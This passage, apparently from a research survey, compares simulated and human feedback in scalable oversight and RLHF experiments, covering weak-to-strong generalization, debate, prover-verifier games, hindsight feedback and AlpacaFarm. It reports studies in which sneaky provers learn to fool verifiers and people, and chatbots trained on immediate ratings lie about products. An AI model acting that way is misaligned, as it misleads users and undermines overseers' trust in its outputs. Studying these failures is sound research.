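The asymmetry argument matters most in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, because these experiments are designed around the human's limits. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant did alone or than they did unaided. Many later experiments replaced the person with a weak or handicapped model.

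Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this substitution in its simplest form. They wanted to know whether a model could learn from a supervisor less capable than itself without picking up the supervisor's mistakes. The experiment had three steps:

- They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
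- They trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included.
- They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

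Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a much weaker model at the level of GPT-2. They then changed the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

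Results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about five more percentage points, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

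It is unclear how much of this would hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiment and the real problem, and both make the experiment easier.

A future model trained on huge amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes, so it could learn to give the answer a human supervisor would give even when that answer is wrong. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, so the good results may partly reflect how hard those errors were to copy.

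The other difference is that the students had probably seen people do many of the tasks, or similar ones, in their pretraining data, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability they already had. Nobody will have written examples of superhuman work for a future model to read, so its best abilities may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues did get a strong vision model to outperform a weak supervisor on image labels it had never seen in pretraining, but they offer this as a proof of concept.

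The asymmetry argument is most convincing here. It holds that the 80% recovery deserves less trust than the 10% one, because the reward-modelling students struggled despite both advantages. Even so, the 10% figure can't be used to predict recovery with human raters. A GPT-2-level model may be a worse judge of chatbot responses than any person a company would hire, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct check: have eight-year-olds supervise today's strongest models and see whether the results look similar.

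### Debate in front of model and human judges

If a weak model and a strong model differ only in ability, the weak one does best by accepting whatever the strong one says. An experiment on oversight therefore has to include some reason to distrust the strong model. Debate does this by having two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, so that a judge has to choose between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time while the judge asks questions.

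Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with both model and human judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Khan and colleagues selected the 21 human judges from 30 annotators, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

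| Help given to the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, and debate adds 28 points to unaided accuracy in each. A researcher who had used only model judges would have picked the right method but overestimated its lead over consultancy, which was 22 points with model judges and 10 with human judges. The simulation understated the benefit of consultancy, which raised human judges' accuracy by three times as much as it raised the models'.

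Human and model judges produced the same ranking because they shared the same handicap of not having read the story. Khan and colleagues point out that a future AI system may exceed its supervisors in reasoning or some other skill, and not only in access to information. They also say the results depend on verified quotations, without which a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

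In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They used only model judges, to save money and time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. The researchers acknowledge that this is a weak test, because the consultant is wrong half the time. A better test is whether judges are more accurate after a debate than when they answer the question directly.

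When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped all but the weakest judge. Results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information. On the text-only tasks in this second group, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the small model Gemma 7B less accurate than when it answered alone. Debate also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

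These disappointing results could reflect a weakness in debate or in the judges, and Kenton and colleagues suspect the judges are at least partly responsible. Developers train language models mostly to answer questions and select training methods using benchmarks that test the same skill, so the models may have had little training in weighing two sides of an argument. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding either had no significant effect or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues recommended training models to judge debates and running the comparison with human judges.

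Later studies with people support debate more clearly than the model results do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy.

The most direct test of the simulation is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which used the same protocol for people and models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. No one had access to an article that was hidden from others. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again. The experiments included 507 people in total.

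People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy it slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. The models did not follow this pattern:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, but the loss for Claude was not. A researcher who had tested debate only on Claude or Gemma would have had good reason to abandon it, but would have been wrong about its effect on people.

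The human gain may be smaller than it looks. Those judges started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the 16 points could be a return to chance. Another group started closer to chance, at 52.0%, and reached 63.0% after reading a debate but before discussing it. That gain was in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The models' failure likely has little to do with debate. The relevant facts were probably in their training data, so they could answer most questions correctly before the debate, and their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by instructing the judges to hold a general belief about each topic, which was false half the time. This lowered accuracy to about 50%, but a model told to believe something false differs from a person who has never heard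 of the topic. Claude judges with a false belief were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. They had been instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues concede that some of the results may reflect how the models resolved this conflict.

They also suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models too far behind. This explanation fits the results for model judges and resembles what Kenton and colleagues found. It fits the human results less well, because Carro and colleagues presume that the gap was widest for people. If people are better than models at weighing arguments but worse at recalling facts, a single scale of ability can't place both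 kinds of judge correctly.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the earlier experiments as agreeing that both human and model judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an exception, since it did no better with debate than with consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, model judges with assigned personas outperformed the human judges, as Carro and colleagues note. A model judge is not reliably easier or harsher than a person, so researchers cannot know in advance which row of the opening table applies.

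All of these studies prompted the debaters rather than training them on the judges' decisions. A judge who copes with a prompted debater may not cope with one trained over thousands of rounds to persuade that judge.

### Training against a small checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models against a simulated judge and then checked the results on people. They started from the problem that training a model only to get the right answer on grade-school maths problems made it more accurate, but also made its written solutions longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

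Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier. Each round works as follows:

- The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
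- The prover trains in both roles against this verifier.
- The new solutions, including the sneaky ones that worked, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifier therefore keeps changing, unlike the fixed proxies of Gao and colleagues. The sneaky prover finds flaws in each verifier, and the next verifier learns to avoid them. Sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool later verifiers.

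The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at checking them. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct. However, training for correctness alone made the solutions even more accurate.

The verifier seems to have kept the prover's solutions readable. Starting from human-written mathematics and staying close to it does not seem to have been enough, because Kirchner and colleagues applied the same small penalty for moving away from the starting model in both kinds of training, and the solutions still became unreadable when the model was trained only for correctness.

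A likely reason for the transfer is that neither the verifier nor the contractors could easily work out the answer independently, so both depended on steps they could follow. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, and the contractors had 45 seconds. The contractors resembled the verifier partly because of this time limit, since most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves in a few minutes.

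Training worked similarly with verifiers from about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's compute. With a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the problems at these extremes. Still, anyone who had tried only the smallest verifier would have concluded that the method fails, although it works with people, and the asymmetry argument tends to overlook this kind of false failure.

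There is weaker evidence that the sneaky solutions also became more convincing to people. Contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. If this result holds, training against a small model also teaches a prover to deceive people. Kirchner and colleagues state this without qualification in their abstract, but the data came from a pilot study that they describe as having design flaws.

### Showing the rater what happens next

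Another simulated result that carried over to people concerns ratings that rely on foresight. A rater usually scores a conversation as soon as it ends, before finding out whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as 1 if it has the required feature and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing as 0. If a chatbot falsely claims that a set is 8K, and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the customer's expected score from buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest chatbot leads the customer to buy nothing, which scores 0, so feedback given before the television arrives favours the lie. After it arrives, the purchase scores −1, which is worse than buying nothing.

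In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. The outcome comes from a model that does not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its score by changing the customer's expectations.

Liang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B play the customer, make the purchase and give the feedback. They collected 11,000 of its preferences for each of two smaller chatbots. When one chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the customer's purchases fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose.

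They then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

| Result with human shoppers | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
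| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The failure and the remedy both appeared with human raters too. The raters' first ratings, made before they knew the outcome, hardly differed between the two chatbots, so a human study that stopped there would have missed the problem. In this case, a simulator with access to the outcome was more informative than those ratings.

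The most important similarity between the human and simulated customers was that neither could see a product's features except by asking the chatbot. Liang and colleagues also told both groups what they needed and scored them by the same formula, so disagreement about what makes a good purchase, which is common among real customers, could not arise.

The evidence is also narrow despite the 200 participants, who saw only ten shopping scenarios, with replies that the chatbots had generated in advance. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten, and the other in none. The very small p-values in the paper (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the value of decisions) are mostly evidence that people reacted differently to these two sets of replies. They are weaker evidence of how often the chatbots would mislead people across the 1,200 scenarios in the full test set. Shoppers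 who could read reviews, or who remembered a bad purchase from the same chatbot, might also be harder to fool than the participants or the model that stood in for them.

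## The view that human judgment has no single function to copy

The first two views differ on how far to trust a simulator, but both rest on the assumption that people's ratings come from something like the shared latent function f, with bias and noise added. The third view is that this assumption is wrong. People may judge responses by something other than what simulators compute, and on many questions they may have no settled preference to report. Some ratings may also matter only because a person gave them, and even a perfect copy could not replace those.

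### Judging decisions instead of totals

Scripted teachers in robotics usually compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people care more about how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best behaviour available. When every action has a predictable result,

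regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

Here R is the clip's total reward, and V is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given position. Knox and colleagues predict a choice by putting the negative of the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula, where simulators usually put the total reward.

The two rules can give different results. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, a van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each cell of ordinary road and 2 for each cell of brick. Suppose the best route crosses two brick cells and two ordinary ones before the destination, so that V(start) is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A covers the two brick cells. Path B goes two cells the wrong way along an ordinary road, so the van will have to come back.

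| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, R | −4 | −2 |
| V(end) | 48 | 42 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |
| Chance of being chosen, by total reward | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | 98% | 2% |

A teacher that compares totals usually picks the van going the wrong way, because that van has spent less so far.

To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them the game with its rewards stated in dollars, and showed each of them 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On the logarithmic penalty also used to train reward models, where lower is better, guessing scores 0.69, total reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores mean that the three methods assigned people's actual answers average probabilities of about 50%, 54%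 and 57%. Regret therefore predicts the answers better than total reward does, but still not well. Ties, which neither formula can predict, lower the probabilities for both.

The experimenters had taught these players the reward function, so nobody had to guess f. Even so, among pairs with the same difference in total reward, the players tended to favour the van that had improved its position more.

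Comparing totals can also hide information that a learner needs. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking because it earns 0.5 on average. If a win earned only 9, the gamble would lose 0.5 on average. In both cases, an error-free teacher that compares totals ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss. A teacher that judges by regret prefers the gamble in the first case and the safe action in the second, whatever the gamble's outcome.

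Knox and colleagues also generated 100 random versions of the delivery game and used each rule both to produce artificial preferences and to learn from them. Regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. This counts against the asymmetry argument, which assumes that people are at least as hard to learn from as a simulator. If people judge by regret, a scripted teacher may be harder to learn from than they are, and a method that fails with it could still work with people.

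With about 20 to 90 real preferences, the regret rule produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the rule that compares totals, but both rules always did so with about 180 or more. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the preferences solely to help the rule that compares totals. Without those preferences, that rule led to behaviour worse than moving at random.

The objection is weaker for chatbots. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two rules coincide when both clips have the same starting point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt roughly fit this description. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either rule. The two rules could still differ in longer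 conversations, where a reply also affects what the user can achieve later.

Regret is still calculated from a single reward function, so a defender of simulation can replace the total with regret and keep f. This argument therefore counts against how simulators use f, not against the existence of f.

### Scripted and human teachers on the same tasks

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared scripted and human teachers directly by training three kinds of reward model on labels from each. The simplest scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The second also uses what happened earlier in the clip. The third, their own Preference Transformer, also learns which moments to weight most. They then trained policies on each reward model and scored the policies by the task's programmed reward or the robot's success rate.

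| Tasks and teacher | Separate moments | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Walking and hopping, scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm, scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The two simpler models did worse with human labels than with the scripted teacher's labels on all three groups of tasks, while Preference Transformer did about as well with both. On walking and hopping, a researcher who had used only the scripted teacher would have chosen the model with memory, but with human labels that model scored almost 13 points less than Preference Transformer.

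That reversal depends on one of the four walking and hopping datasets, on which Preference Transformer averaged 39 with scripted labels and 69 with human ones. Its scores varied by about 30 points from run to run. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer ranks first with both kinds of labels.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often the teachers agreed, and described disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher preferred a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal even though it had flipped over, while the human teacher preferred the other robot. Kim and colleagues warn that evaluation with scripted teachers "can generate misleading information".

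The human teachers were the researchers themselves, who followed written instructions to mark down robots that had fallen, wandered or landed unsteadily. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from rules that somebody could add to the script. The scoring also favours the scripted teacher, because a policy that learns to land steadily earns no extra score for it if the programmed reward does not measure landings.

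The maze results are the hardest to interpret. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a serious bug in the maze benchmark. The goal changes from run to run in the recorded data, but it is always the same in the test environment. They left the benchmark out of their comparison of three methods. Their method skips the reward model and moves the policy towards the behaviour in preferred clips. The other two use Preference Transformer's reward model but train the policy with different algorithms, IQL and CQL.

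With human labels, the direct method averaged 78.8 on walking, hopping and running, compared with 67.8 for IQL and 62.2 for CQL. When An and colleagues switched to scripted labels, the first two did about as well as before, but CQL did much worse. They conclude that researchers should not treat human and scripted preferences as interchangeable. However, the ranking stayed the same because CQL was already last. In this case the scripted labels distorted how far CQL trailed the other methods, which matters less to someone who only wants to know which method is best.

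### Answers without a settled preference behind them

Scripted teachers and regret-based models both assume that a person who answers a question has a preference about it. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much of the data used for alignment has the same problem.

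They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference contains some information, but a different wording may bring other considerations to mind and change the answer. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. They are concerned with harm, political neutrality and other contested values.

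They tested this on two existing datasets in which people rated AI responses or prompts on a scale of about 100 points. In the first, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 20% of these pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the AI answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

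Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 conflicts in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion about the task and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions are weak evidence of what people were thinking, because the classification depends largely on the content. For example, a conflict over a greeting counts as a non-attitude, and one over whether Kanye West is a good role model counts as a constructed preference.

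In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

People who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, so these inconsistencies were not purely random and averaging would not remove them. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

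Some of the 18.6% may reflect close votes that would also reverse if people were removed at random, though random removal would not systematically push the average towards harm. The scale could explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering might remove lenient people as well as unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

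They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. A simulator therefore cannot use descriptions of people to determine which personas should be inconsistent.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset. After some comparisons, they had to explain their choice while the page showed only the response they had chosen. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it.

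Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One person had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, this person praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness", and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

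It is tempting to conclude that 91% of the choices had no preference behind them, but the explanations suggest otherwise:

| Explanation given after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the response is the wrong one | 9% |
| Matches the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matches the response shown after the swap | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

In more than a third of cases, people seem to have remembered their reasons without objecting to the swap. The experiment also partly tests memory, because the two responses no longer appeared side by side. In ordinary data collection, the computer records the choice before any such swap could happen, so choice blindness alone would not corrupt the label. Asking people to make the same comparison again a week later would test stability better, and Wu lists this as future work.

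Wu also tried a version of the experiment on 15 language models, telling each one that it had chosen the response it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Some models resisted because they could reread their own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim in 1.5% of cases when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but in 51.7% when its first answer had been a choice without reasoning. When a user simply pressed the models to reconsider, half of those with clean data gave in more than 91% of the time. A panel of prompted models may therefore be steadier than people in one format and less steady in another, for reasons unrelated to how people remember their choices.

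### Judging what seems to have happened

A person with perfectly stable values can still give misleading ratings, because people rate what they think the system did. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is an example. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the problem mathematically. They assume that a person values certain features of behaviour, and that each feature has a fixed worth:

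true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its worth)

rating = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its worth)

Suppose a grasp is worth 10 and smooth movement is worth 2. The hand moves smoothly but stops in front of the ball. The true value is 2, but a rater who believes the hand has grasped the ball gives it 12. A simulator that scores the actual behaviour would give 2, so it would leave out the error that the policy can learn to exploit.

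If researchers know what the person believed, they can sometimes work out a clip's true value from the ratings. Suppose the same person watches another smooth clip, sees that the hand has missed, and gives it 2. Smooth movement must then be worth 2 and a grasp 10, so the first clip's true value is 2. But if the person believes that the hand moved smoothly and grasped the ball in every clip, every rating is 12. Researchers can then tell only that the two features are worth 12 together, not how much a smooth miss is worth.

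Lang and Forré prove the general result that researchers can recover the true values if weighted sums of the believed features across all the clips people rated can reproduce the actual features of every possible behaviour. The theorem assumes ideal ratings and a known set of beliefs, and they did not test it on people.

The theory fits the study by Liang and colleagues, in which false claims misled both real and simulated television shoppers. A simulator can make the same mistakes as people if its input is limited to what they see and it draws similar conclusions, but a model with more knowledge than a person may draw different ones.

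In this theory, f exists, but people apply it to their beliefs and not to the output itself. Two people with the same values can then rate the same output differently because one knows more, and one person can change a rating after learning something new.

### Ratings that count because a person gave them

So far, the question has been whether a simulator could give the same answers as people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks what makes an annotator's answer count and distinguishes three possible roles.

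Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. The OpenAI researchers who developed InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for their agreement with those preferences. A simulator could do this job, and the designers could check it the same way, by comparing its answers with their own, which are correct by definition.

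When annotators serve as evidence, they help designers learn something they don't already know. This could be a fact, such as whether a medical answer is correct, in which case an accurate enough simulator could replace them. It could also be what a community finds offensive. A simulator can only forecast that, so someone has to keep surveying the community to check whether the forecast is still right.

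When human judgment serves as authority, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves. Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree. A single contractor has no such right, but a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to accept its decisions.

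Even a perfectly accurate simulator can't take over this last role, just as an opinion poll that predicted every vote correctly would still not be an election. But a simulator could help carry out what a legitimate group has decided. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles and a language model applies them to individual outputs, which Coyne describes as extending the group's judgments. Jury learning, Coyne's own example of the authority model, goes further by predicting how each annotator would label a new case. A practitioner decides which groups should sit on the jury and in what proportions. Because the jurors' votes are simulated, whatever authority they have must come from the people whose labels the system learned from and from whoever has the right to choose the jury.

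The authority argument is also limited to cases where simulated ratings shape a released system that its developer presents as answering to the public. Most studies that use simulators use them in place of paid contractors, who have no authority on Coyne's account. A researcher who uses simulated votes to compare two training methods is not deciding how anyone's chatbot will behave.

The three roles suggest another reason why ratings may not fit a single function. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that such an instruction leaves people unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Annotators who choose differently are answering different questions, and averaging their answers won't produce a sensible answer to any of them. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often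 disagree. Clearer instructions could reduce the problem without any change to the simulator.

### Building the defects into a simulator

Defenders of simulation can reply that all of these defects, except a lack of authority, are patterns in how people answer, and that anyone who can describe a pattern precisely enough to measure it can also program it. In the general formula, f(x) and b_i(x) would then depend not only on the output x but also on the wording of the question, the order of the options and the evaluator's beliefs.

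Each addition needs its own human data. Ghafouri and colleagues list what it takes to detect unstable answers, and the other studies suggest what the remaining defects would require:

| Defect | Change to the simulator | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| People don't compare totals | Use regret, or learn a weight for each moment | Choices between clips on which the rules disagree |
| Answers change over time | Set how often each kind of answer reverses | The same people answering the same questions in separate sessions |
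| Answers depend on presentation | Add effects for wording and order | Equivalent questions in several wordings, with the options in random order |
| People understand "helpful" differently | Give each meaning its own scoring function | Many ratings per person on each criterion, and interviews |
| People misjudge what happened | Model their beliefs | Accounts of what raters thought they saw, alongside what really happened |

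Very little existing data meets these requirements. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because, unlike most widely used datasets, they contain similar items rated by the same person. Measuring a single defect takes a manageable amount of data. If people reverse about 10% of their answers, measuring that rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 repeated comparisons. But the rate may differ between greetings and medical advice, or between one wording and another, and each combination of topic and wording needs its own sample.

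Evenly spread errors are a poor substitute for human ones. Wu trained reward models on data in which 30% of the labels were reversed. When the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, the models learned almost nothing, but when they were on the clearest pairs, learning was largely unaffected. A simulator with the right overall error rate could therefore still be very misleading about how well a method copes with human raters.

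Ghafouri and colleagues make a different objection. They agree that a richer model of noise could reproduce the patterns they found, but say that developers should discard non-attitudes and may be able to use constructed preferences with caution. A simulator that faithfully copied the person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 would help test whether a training method can handle such raters, but not whether the resulting greeting was any good.

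A simulated study needs labels to train on and a standard for scoring the result. Better models of human error improve the labels. The standard is much harder to establish if people's preferences depend on how someone asks, because there may then be no single right ranking for the simulator to recover. Studies with real people have the same problem. According to Wu, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* found that simple changes in wording or display shift annotators' preferences, so two careful human studies of the same methods could also disagree about which is best.

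## Do methods rank the same under simulated and human feedback?

The most direct test is to train with each method twice, once on simulated feedback and once on human feedback, and compare the two rankings. Kim and colleagues did this with three reward models for robots, and the rankings differed on one of three groups of tasks. For language models, the main test is still AlpacaFarm, the simulator with 13 prompted annotators that Dubois and colleagues released in 2023.

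### Training the same methods twice

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small language model, on 10,000 instructions with example responses. They call this starting model SFT 10k, for supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and both crowdworkers and simulated annotators chose one response from each pair.

Five of the simulated annotators run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts ask the model to prefer long or short responses. Because human labels are less consistent than simulated ones, Dubois and colleagues randomly reversed about a quarter of the training labels. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for a thousand from crowdworkers.

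Four methods learned from both kinds of label:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a proxy reward model.
- Best-of-1024 is best-of-n sampling with 1,024 responses to each prompt.
- Expert iteration picks winners in the same way, then fine-tunes the policy on them.
- Binary FeedME uses no reward model and fine-tunes the policy on the preferred response in each pair.

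Evaluators compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with responses from Davinci003. Both columns show win rates. For the four methods above, simulated annotators supplied both the training labels and the final judgments (without the coin tosses) in the simulated column, and people supplied both in the human column. The other six models did not learn from these labels, so only the judge differs between the columns.

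| Model | Simulated win rate | Rank | Human win rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 1 | 69.8% | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 2 | 52.9% | 3 |
| PPO | 46.8% | 3 | 55.1% | 2 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 4 | 50.7% | 4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 5 | 45.7% | 5 |
| SFT 52k (more examples) | 39.2% | 6 | 40.7% | 7 |
| SFT 10k (starting model) | 36.7% | 7 | 44.3% | 6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 8 | 37.9% | 8 |
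| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 9 | 32.5% | 9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 10 | 6.5% | 10 |

The usual measure of how well two rankings match is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Four models in the table move by one place, so the sum of d² is 4. With ten models, ρ is 1 − 24/990 = 0.976. Dubois and colleagues count eleven systems, although their table gives both win rates for only ten. With eleven, ρ would be 1 − 24/1,320 = 0.982. Both values round to the 0.98 they report.

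Simulated and human scores match less well than the ranks. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each score about nine points lower with human judges, and PPO scores eight points higher. One likely reason is that the simulated annotators tend to favour responses from the model they run on, a bias Dubois and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much so few methods can show

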